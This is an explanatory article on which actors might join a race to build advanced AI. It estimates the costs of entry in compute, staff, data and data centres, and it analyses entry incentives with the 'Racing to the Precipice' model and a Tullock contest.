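# Who would join a race for advanced AI: technology platforms, states, venture-funded companies, and criminal or terrorist groups

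## What it means to join the race, and who the candidates are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which the system must meet that standard in every cognitive domain and be able to act alone over long periods in pursuit of complex goals. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived.

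Several companies are openly trying to build it. Who else could join them depends largely on how such systems come into being.

### Training a model and running it

Today's leading systems are neural networks, programs that contain a great many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, developers feed the network text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error until the output improves. The result is a very large file of numbers. Running the model means loading the weights onto chips and giving it a question or a task. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date, so it eventually loses that status, often within months.

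Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. If an Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts commonly use as a yardstick, manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of that size would take roughly 8,000 years on one chip and about a month on a hundred thousand.

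Running a finished model takes far less than training one. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can do it, without the data, research staff or months of computation needed for training. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), while others guard them closely. This affects who can take part, because an actor that could never train a frontier model might still get hold of one. However, the weights alone do not enable that actor to build the next model. And although one copy is cheap to run, running thousands is expensive, especially since newer models use more computation for each answer.

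### Why people speak of a race

The idea of a race depends on the belief that the winner would gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction of the argument, AGI would do most or all human labour, and large numbers of AGI systems working together would speed up science and economic growth. The resulting wealth and technology would bring military superiority. Many people add recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors, so the leader's advantage would grow too fast for anyone to catch up. If AGI is also close and a rival is trying to build it, hurrying looks like self-interest. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled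 on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

It is unclear whether an early lead would last. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, uses an economic model of two competing blocs, one of which starts 3 to 24 months ahead. The model tracks the gaps between them in technology, how widely they use it, hardware and, in some versions, capital. Sytsma ran it 4,000 times with parameters drawn from wide ranges. In about a fifth of the runs, the economies tended back towards parity. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the system was unstable, but the leader ended up only about 30 percent richer on average.

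These shares depend on the model's assumptions, so they don't mean there is an 80 percent chance that a lead will last. The parameter that decides whether a technology gap widens itself was drawn evenly from −0.30 to +0.50, so about five in eight runs assumed self-reinforcing progress from the outset. Those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. The model also assumes that AGI works reliably and can replace human labour perfectly. It supports only the conditional claim that if AI strongly accelerates its own improvement, and rivals can't copy the results quickly, a short head start could grow into dominance. The second condition is doubtful. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

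Analysts also disagree about who is racing. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, despite what American politicians believe. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger claim, that the US–China race is largely a fiction and the real contest is between companies, most of them American. Part of the confusion is that "race" can refer to several kinds of competition. RAND analysts have identified five races between countries, over AGI development, military power, adoption across the economy, influence over the global AI ecosystem, and the management of large-scale risk. A country can compete hard in the last four without ever attempting to build AGI.

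Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count an actor as racing only if the wish to reach AGI before others mainly drives its decisions about frontier AI. This definition is sensible for arguing about whether racing is wise, but too narrow for working out who might end up with such systems. A company could build a frontier model mainly to protect its advertising business, and a gang could steal one with no interest in being first. "Taking part" is the more useful notion here because it includes both.

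### What earlier lists left out

GoodAI, a Prague company that works on general AI, and the AI Roadmap Institute, which it founded, made an early attempt to list the actors. On 29 May 2017 six people met at GoodAI's office to discuss how a dangerous race might unfold. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017) reported the results and assumed that the first mover's advantage would be decisive. One of its roadmaps follows the decisions of a few main actors, such as companies, governments and rogue actors. The roadmap drew on a much longer working list of eighteen kinds of actor, including militaries, private investors, the media and religious groups, and eleven possible motives, including ego and revenge.

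The list mixes actors who might build AGI with those who could only influence the builders. It doesn't connect the motives to the actors or describe what any actor would need. It includes theft and espionage, but as events that might happen during a race rather than as ways of entering one.

A follow-up workshop in Tokyo that October addressed more directly what it would take to build AGI. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership recorded the assumption that AGI would require a large, well-funded project with heavy infrastructure, along with two counter-assumptions. The first was that a few key insights might come from a small group, as Google Search came from outside the established companies. The second was that small groups might add their own insights to work that bigger groups had already done. The list of possible builders is short if the assumption is right, but could be very long if either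 counter-assumption is. So far, the growth of training compute has favoured large projects at the frontier. The second counter-assumption has held up better than the first, because open-weight models give small groups something substantial to build on.

GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) then presented three scenarios about an imaginary company, C1. In the first, C1 builds AGI while others are still racing, becomes anxious, deploys the system before testing it properly and loses control of it. In the second, developers take safety seriously and either collaborate or work in secret. In the third, narrow AI gradually develops into AGI. C1 has no budget, owner or history, so the reader cannot tell whether it is a start-up or a conglomerate. Governments mostly collect taxes and provide welfare, and none of them builds AGI. One branch of the second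 scenario has aged well, in which several AGIs might appear at about the same time because of a leak, because competitors were close behind, or because the creator gave the technology away.

*Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018) offers the simplest classification, dividing possible developers into states, corporations and rogue actors. States would want AGI for strategic advantage. Corporations, which already led the research, would want to be first to market and might cut corners on safety. Rogue actors were individuals or groups with no national or corporate agenda. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy worried that they would build AGI without oversight, some of them with malicious intent. They argued that it would be unwise to assume that a lack of resources was an insurmountable obstacle for such groups, but did not estimate how large the obstacle was.

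They also treated building a system and getting hold of one as much the same thing. As an example, they asked the reader to imagine hackers releasing an AGI instead of WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017. But WannaCry relied on a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and then lost, and in December 2017 the US government blamed North Korea for the attack. If that attribution is right, their example of a rogue actor was a state using another state's tool.

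Later lists of candidates vary widely in length. The Institute for Law & AI's literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, names dozens of companies, agencies and organisations and allows for future laboratories not yet known, but it has no heading for criminal or terrorist groups. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the race as a game between two primary actors, the United States and China. That may be enough for studying deterrence, but it can't show who else might join the race.

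### Four classes and two ways of arriving

Sorting the candidates by what they already have, and by whom they answer to, gives four classes:

- Technology platforms are very large companies that own data centres and already have a mass of customers, such as Google or Microsoft. A laboratory inside a platform belongs with its parent, so Google DeepMind counts as part of Google.
- States can tax, legislate, conscript expertise and keep secrets. They are very unequal: oiip's *The Great AI Game*, from an Austrian institute for international affairs, argues that no state outside the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to every layer of AI technology.
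- Venture-funded companies live on investors' money and have to keep persuading investors to supply more of it.
- Criminal and terrorist groups pursue profit or political violence outside the law. "Rogue actor" is a vaguer term that also takes in hobbyists and careless researchers, whose resources and aims are quite different.

The four groups overlap. A company may take money from both a platform and a government. Universities and open-source communities do not fit well into any group, although they supply people and methods to all four.

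Two further terms describe how an actor joins the race. A late entrant starts serious work after others have reached the frontier. A side entrant has its main business or purpose elsewhere and turns existing money, chips, data or staff to advanced AI. Either can come from any class, and one actor can be both. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, was a late entrant that raised money from investors. The Chinese company DeepSeek was also a late entrant, and it was a side entrant because it grew out of a hedge fund.

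### Leader, follower, holder

An actor can take part in the race at three levels. A leader builds at the frontier. OpenAI is a leader because its new models are regularly among the most capable anywhere.

A follower builds its own models months or years behind the leader. DeepSeek became the best-known example in January 2025, when it released R1 about four months after OpenAI first showed o1. Both models were trained to reason step by step. The capability lag is the time between the first model to reach a given level of capability and another actor's first model at that level.

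A holder has a capable model that someone else built. A hospital that downloads R1 and runs it on its own machines is a holder, and so is someone who steals a copy. Someone who pays to use a chatbot is not a holder, because the provider keeps the weights and can close the account.

The levels describe what an actor can produce or possess, not how much harm or good it can do. A holder with a single dangerous purpose may matter more than a follower that sells office software. But a holder falls further behind the frontier unless it can obtain newer models, because its own copy does not improve.

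### Four questions for any candidate

To judge whether a particular actor could take part, and at which level, one has to ask:

1. Can it meet the cost? Money is only part of this. An actor also needs chips, electricity and people who know how to use them, and it may be unable to buy these even if it is rich.
2. Does it have a reason? Many organisations that could afford to train a large model would gain more by renting one.
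3. Which route is open to it? It might train a model from scratch, adapt an open-weight model, train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), buy a company that has the staff, or steal. Each route has its own price, and most of them lead only to following or holding.
4. How far behind would it arrive? If an early lead is decisive, arriving a year late may be worth nothing. If leads fade, it may be nearly as good as coming first.

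The answers depend on one another. A cheaper route usually lengthens the lag, which can remove the reason for entering.

An actor's class does not determine whether it will stay in the race. The Institute for Law & AI listed both Anthropic and Adept as leading firms pursuing AGI. Both were young, investor-funded companies with founders from leading AI laboratories. Adept had raised more than $400 million, which was a lot for a start-up but not for a company building frontier models. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and part of its team, and Adept explained that its original plan would have required it to devote much of its attention to raising money for models. Three months earlier, Amazon had completed a $4 billion investment in Anthropic, which continued to build frontier models.

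## Estimating what it costs to enter

The cost of entry is the cost of the final training run, which outsiders can estimate fairly well, plus everything else an actor has to pay for. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the final run of GPT-4, OpenAI's frontier model of 2023, cost $40 million and that the hardware it used cost $800 million to buy. Both are fair answers to the question of what GPT-4 cost, but neither includes the researchers, the data or the failed experiments. The $400 million that Adept raised would have paid for about ten such runs, but only half of the hardware.

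### The final training run

The final run produces the model that a company releases. Cottier and colleagues, based at the research organisation Epoch AI and at Stanford, estimated its cost for 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it came out. Their main method charges a run for the value that the hardware loses while the run occupies it. Hardware loses value because newer chips do more for the same money, and the study put this loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28 percent. Leaving out electricity, the cost of a run is approximately:

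value of the hardware at the start × years in use × 0.32

The 0.32 is 0.14 × ln 10, and it treats the hardware's loss of value over a year as linear. A three-month run on hardware worth $100 million therefore costs about $8 million in lost value.

A second method multiplies the hours of chip time by cloud rental prices. Its estimates are about twice as high on average, probably because large developers own their chips or negotiate private rates. Costs grew at a similar rate under both methods from 2016, by a factor of 2.4 a year under the first and 2.5 under the second. Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

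That study is now out of date, and the current figures are somewhat different. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and training costs are rising by a factor of 3.5 a year. Costs rise more slowly than compute because chip performance per dollar has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. These figures are roughly consistent, since 5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4.

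The jump from 2.4 to 3.5 doesn't necessarily mean that cost growth has accelerated. The older study covered all kinds of AI model, and its estimate rises to about 3 without models trained on Google's in-house chips, whose cost is hard to estimate. There is also some evidence of slower growth. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, finds that the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch's database rose only about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. That implies a top run of around $400 million and growth by a factor of about 2 a year. But developers now disclose so little about their largest runs that the database may well be missing more expensive ones.

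### Experiments, staff and data

Most of the cost of developing a frontier model falls outside the final training run, though quoted figures often cover only that run. Before it, a company also pays to test ideas at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models that it never releases.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how large this hidden part is at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with 9.6 percent of it going to the final runs of released models. The other two, MiniMax and Z.ai, are much smaller Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute, 22.6 percent of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3 percent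 of it on final runs. Denain and Wu took the research totals from the listing documents. For the final runs, they estimated the operations used to train each released model, converted these into chip-hours and priced them at $1.50 to $3 an hour.

The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40 percent of the company's final-run spending went on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the company's final-run share to about 12 percent, but that is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models.

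Denain and Wu also used these shares to test whether followers need fewer experiments. A follower can learn from the leaders which ideas work, so final runs should take a larger part of its research compute. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't. They call the result inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide error bars. The share is a weak test in any case, because a follower that saved equally on experiments and final runs would have the same share as a leader. In absolute terms, the two Chinese companies spent 23 to 35 times less than OpenAI, but they were also working further from the frontier.

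To account for experiments, Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, based on evidence from older models such as GPT-3. OpenAI's spending in 2024 implies a factor of ten. The two ratios measure different things, because the second compares a whole year of research, including work on later models and failed ideas, with that year's releases. The lower range seems right for an actor that wants to build one model using a known method, while a company that wants to stay in the race should expect a factor closer to ten.

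Cottier and colleagues found that pay for research staff, including shares in the company, made up 29 to 49 percent of the full cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. They assumed a median package of $330,000 a year. The number of credited contributors rose from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4.

More recent figures come from company accounts, as broken down by Epoch AI. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent 15 percent of its expenses on staff and 45 percent on research compute. In the first half of that year, Z.ai spent 23 percent on staff and 59 percent on research compute. Anthropic spent about 42 percent of its 2025 expenses on research compute, though that figure rests on press reports. Running the whole company, including serving its customers, thus cost about 1.7 to 2.4 times as much as the research compute.

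Cottier and colleagues left out the cost of acquiring data, which has since become a large expense. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars, including spending on simulated environments where models practise tasks. An entrant could save this money by using free text from the web, but its model would probably be worse, since the same essay argues that better data accounts for much of the recent progress in AI.

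### Chips, power and time to build

An actor that wants its own data centre faces a much larger initial payment. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. A gigawatt is roughly what a million American homes consume. The estimate assumes Nvidia servers, American prices and power from the grid. The total comes to about $8.5 billion a year when spread over the life of the equipment, but would be $13 billion if the servers lasted only three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

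The cost per gigawatt depends on whether "a gigawatt" means the power that reaches the servers or the power that the whole facility draws, which includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power and about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

At the prices and usage in Epoch's model, electricity costs only about $590 million a year, or 7 percent of the total. But even an actor with plenty of money may be stopped because no grid can supply its project. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts of AI data centres would take about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity and 90 percent of Britain's, although either country could host a few gigawatt-scale sites.

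Some entrants could manage with a smaller site. Training Gemini Ultra required about 35 megawatts, according to *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), a summary of the work by Cottier and colleagues. A 100-megawatt site would cost very roughly $4 billion. But the leaders now use far larger sites. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips.

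Building a gigawatt data center takes about 2.1 years, and a newcomer would probably need longer. Epoch AI measures from the start of land clearing or construction until the first gigawatt is online, which excludes the time needed to find land, raise money and negotiate for power. The sample consists of American projects by companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, which have more money and experience than most potential entrants.

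Developers that rent compute avoid construction and the upfront payment. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Confusing rented with owned compute can therefore badly distort an estimate. Charging a renter for the whole cluster would put GPT-4's hardware cost at $800 million, when the training run used up about a twentieth of that value. The opposite mistake is to treat rented capacity as an asset that the renter could keep using or sell if its income stopped.

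Renting compute at the frontier is also much less flexible than it sounds. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments had reached about $265.6 billion by mid-2026. Its contracts with Google and Amazon require it to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Its contract with SpaceXAI is looser because either side can end it on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Anthropic also buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more per unit when it needs chips at short notice. A renter without a long payment record might well get worse terms.

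### Why the price falls and rises at once

All these prices have a date attached. Chips get cheaper for the work they do, and algorithmic efficiency improves, meaning that developers need less computation to reach a given capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out what this does to the field of competitors. They write the performance *p* that an actor gets from an investment *i* as

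*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more performance each year, which helps the richest actors too. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) earlier described both effects for training data.

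One example of the access effect is the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. To show how the two effects combine, Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. The large investor reaches a new capability first, followed by the company and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to something better, so cheaper training lets more actors in without removing the leader's advantage.

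Assuming constant budgets and equal access to new methods tends to understate the leaders' advantage. Large investors have raised their spending faster than anyone else, which widens the gap. They also keep their methods to themselves. OpenAI, for example, published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about the design of GPT-4 in 2023.

Followers can catch up where performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task can't buy a useful lead. A candidate that needs only a certain level of capability for its purpose just has to wait for the price of that level to fall.

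### A worked example

Suppose that a frontier run costs $1 billion today, a round number that is more than twice what Poleg's chart implies for the most expensive known run. Suppose also that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold each year. That figure goes back to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which used 231 models to find that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pools this with other estimates, including 2.5 times a year from image recognition and 3.2 from the falling price of running open-weight models.

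Over two years, better methods would cut the compute needed to match today's capability by a factor of 9 (3 per year), and better chips would cut the price of that compute by a factor of 2.2 (1.49 per year). A training run that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $50 million. Over the same period, the cost of a frontier run would grow 3.5 times a year, to about $12 billion.

For an actor that will arrive in two years, then, today's price is 20 times too high if the actor wants today's capability and 12 times too low if it wants to lead. At Epoch's $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt site, the $50 million run would occupy the site for about two days. The $12 billion run would occupy one site for 17 months, or six sites for just under three months.

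Final training runs are only part of the cost. If they take 10 to 23 percent of research compute, as at OpenAI and MiniMax, a company whose final runs cost $50 million a year spends about $220 million to $520 million on research compute. Including staff, customer service and other expenses, it needs roughly $400 million to $1.2 billion a year. An actor that builds a single model by a known recipe might need only $60 million to $200 million of compute, based on the lower multiples from Cottier and colleagues.

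If the leader's training run costs $12 billion, applying OpenAI's ratio of research compute to training-run cost gives a research compute budget of about $125 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on all its compute in 2026, triple the amount for 2025. A $125 billion research budget two years later is plausible if that growth continues, but unaffordable if investors lose patience.

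The result for followers is very sensitive to the efficiency figure:

| Efficiency gain per year | Cost of today's $1 billion run in two years |
|---|---|
| 2 times | $113 million |
| 3 times | $50 million |
| 10 times | $4.5 million |
| 20 times | $1.1 million |
| 50 times | $180,000 |

All of these rates have some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critique of such figures, cites a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, forecasts 20 for the following year, with a range from 2 to 200.

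The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The figure of 3 covers only the main phase of training and uses data up to 2023. The higher figures include at least some of the later training that teaches models to reason, and some of them count distilled models without counting the compute used to train the stronger models they were distilled from. Costs may fall much faster for an actor that can distill from others' models than for one that works alone.

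The data are also sparse. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the improvement would be 5¹², or 244 million times. For an entrant that trains its own model from scratch, a threefold improvement per year seems a sensible central assumption, and tenfold is a serious possibility. I would not plan around the bottom rows of the table, which show how little the measurements rule out.

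The estimated cost of a frontier run is less sensitive to the assumptions, but it still varies widely. If costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, as they did in the older study, the leading run will cost about $6 billion in two years. At the slower pace in Poleg's chart, it will cost $4 billion. Under the original assumptions, the cost of today's capability falls to $224 million after one year and $11 million after three, while the cost of a frontier run rises to $3.5 billion and $43 billion over the same periods.

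A newcomer may also be less efficient than the leaders. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, and that part of the efficiency advantage is proprietary. An entrant that needs ten times as much compute as the best developer would pay $500 million to match the $50 million run.

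Developers with small budgets may also benefit less from algorithmic progress. Earlier research estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, could account for a gain of less than 100 times at small scales, and its experiments suggest that much of the rest appears only when developers use a lot of compute. In one comparison, a modern design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one in a tiny run and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. The experiments were far smaller than any commercial training run, so the size of the effect at the frontier is uncertain. The effect should hurt a university laboratory more than an actor with $50 million, which can rent enough H100 time at $2 an hour for more than 10^25 operations, about the scale of GPT-4.

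An actor that starts building a gigawatt site today will finish it around the time that today's frontier capability costs $50 million to train. If it wants only that capability, it can wait and rent computing power instead. Spending the $38 billion makes sense only for an actor that wants to stay near the frontier or expects to run models on a very large scale.

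## Judging whether an actor has reason to enter

Whether an actor gains more by building its own model than by renting or downloading one depends on what it wants the model for.

### Six motives

Profit is the easiest motive to check. A company that enters for profit expects customers to pay more for its models than the models cost to develop, and it should leave when it no longer expects this.

A company can have good reason to fund an AI project that never makes money if the project protects its existing business. If a company earns $50 billion a year from a product that a rival's AI might replace, it can sensibly spend several billion a year on models to keep its customers. An analyst who looks only at the AI division's losses would wrongly expect the company to give up.

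National security and fear of dependence are easy to confuse as reasons to enter. A state that wants military superiority has to be ahead of its rivals, while an actor that fears dependence only wants to be sure that nobody can cut it off. For that, being a follower may be enough, and sometimes being a holder is. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei has backed restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and measures against unauthorised distillation. Such proposals give any country they might restrict a reason to develop its own models.

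Some people enter the field out of scientific ambition. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls that he began as a biologist and moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. But people rarely fund data centres for this reason, and a scientist who mainly wants a cure should be happy for someone else's AI to find it.

Some founders also believe that their project would be safer than a rival's. Unusually, this motive grows stronger as the technology looks more dangerous. Amodei writes that Anthropic's founders thought a careful company could lower the total risk from AI by developing safety methods and setting an example that others would copy. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he admits that the example works better if the company is ahead, and that being ahead speeds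 up the whole field. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. If so, the motive can spread, because each new project gives other worried founders one more rival they distrust.

Most actors have several motives and publicize the one that makes them look best. It helps to ask whether the actor would still build if it could rent an equally good model cheaply, with a guaranteed supply. A company that only wants to use AI in its products wouldn't, but a state that doesn't trust any guarantee probably would. It also helps to ask how much the actor would mind if a particular rival built AGI safely first, which is a variable in the best-known model of an AI race.

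### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that can get ahead by neglecting safety. The model has four main quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, drawn at random from an even spread between 0 and *μ*.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
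- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is its skill *c* minus its level of safety *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. Skill mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, but a team can gain a lot by reducing safety when *μ* is small.

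Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds ε/*n* to the team's chance of causing a disaster. The expected gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and teams take full precautions if this value is 1 or more.

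If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk.

If every team has full information, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it.

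With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own.

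In *AI arms race*, readers on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the model has no regulator and that some safety work also makes a system more useful. Adding a regulator or accounting for such safety work would weaken the temptation to cut corners. The model also assumes that every team feels the same enmity toward all the others, whereas a real state would mind an ally's success much less than an enemy's.

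For judging entry, the larger problem is that the model fixes the number of teams, with no entry cost and no option to stay out. It can be extended by asking whether an outsider with the same values would join two existing teams, again with *μ* = 1 and no information. If enmity is 1, the outsider gets nothing by staying out. If it joins, it has a one-in-three chance of winning, and the winner's AI has a one-in-three chance of working, so joining is worth 1/9. The outsider therefore joins, even though this raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. If enmity is 0.5, the outsider gets 0.5 by staying out, because the two teams take full precautions. Joining would lower everyone's safety to two-thirds and reduce the outsider's payoff to 0.44, so it stays out even though entry is free.

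### How many entrants the prize can support

Entry is far from free, of course. A simple way to include the cost is a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, which works like a raffle. Each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total spending. If the prize is worth *V* and competitor *i* spends *x*ᵢ out of a total of *X*, it expects to gain

*V* × *x*ᵢ/*X* − *x*ᵢ

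It should keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *V*(*X* − *x*ᵢ)/*X*² = 1. With *n* equal competitors, *X* = *nx*, so each spends *x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². Subtracting this from its expected winnings of *V*/*n* leaves

*V*/*n* − *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*² = *V*/*n*²

Now suppose that each competitor must also pay a fixed cost *F* before it can compete at all. Entry is worthwhile while *V*/*n*² is at least *F*, so it stops near

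*n* = √(*V*/*F*)

If the prize is worth $1 trillion and the fixed cost is $10 billion, there is room for 10 entrants. If the fixed cost is $100 billion, there is room for only 3, because a fourth entrant would expect $62.5 billion from a contest that costs $100 billion to join. If the fixed cost is $38 billion, roughly the price of a gigawatt data centre, there is room for 5.

*F* is only the spending needed to become a serious competitor. Spending on getting ahead is *x*, which can be much larger. With 10 entrants, each spends $90 billion on top of its $10 billion entry fee, so together they spend the whole value of the prize. Treating all of a leading company's spending as *F* would count *x* twice and underestimate the number of entrants.

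More competitors will enter if coming second is also worth something. Suppose the runner-up gets a prize *W*, and the same spending determines each loser's chance of getting it. Each entrant then expects *V*/*n*² + *W*(2*n* − 1)/(*n*²(*n* − 1)) before paying the fixed cost *F*. A subsidy also encourages entry, because it reduces the *F* that the entrant itself has to pay.

Overconfidence can matter even more. If every entrant believes that its money is *k* times as effective as its rivals' money, entry stops near *n* = 1 + *k*(√(*V*/*F*) − 1). The table compares these cases for a first prize of $1 trillion:

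| Case | Entrants if *F* is $10 billion | Entrants if *F* is $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Basic contest | 10 | 3 |
| Second prize of $300 billion | 12 | 4 |
| Subsidy for half of *F* | 14 | 4 |
| Each entrant thinks itself twice as effective | 19 | 5 |

In the overconfident case with the lower fixed cost, 19 entrants each spend a total of $100 billion and win $53 billion on average. A crowded field is therefore weak evidence that entering is a good idea.

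Nobody knows the prize, *V*, well enough to use this formula as a forecast. A prize of $10 trillion with a fixed cost of $100 billion brings the number back to 10. Because the formula takes a square root, overestimating the prize fourfold only doubles the predicted number of entrants. Real candidates also differ, and those with the lowest fixed cost relative to what they stand to gain should enter first. For a company defending an old business, the prize includes the profits it would otherwise lose. The model is most useful for working out whether a change would raise or lower the number of entrants. If fixed costs grew 3.5 times a year, as training costs have, and the prize stayed the same, the number of viable entrants would nearly halve each year.

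### What players did in a simulated race

People in a race may not behave as these models assume. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games of the role-play exercise *Intelligence Rising* held between September 2020 and July 2024. In the standard design, two teams play states and two play multinational technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI technologies, without knowing what the others will do. Teams can keep some choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, taking account of each team's budget and military, cyber and diplomatic power.

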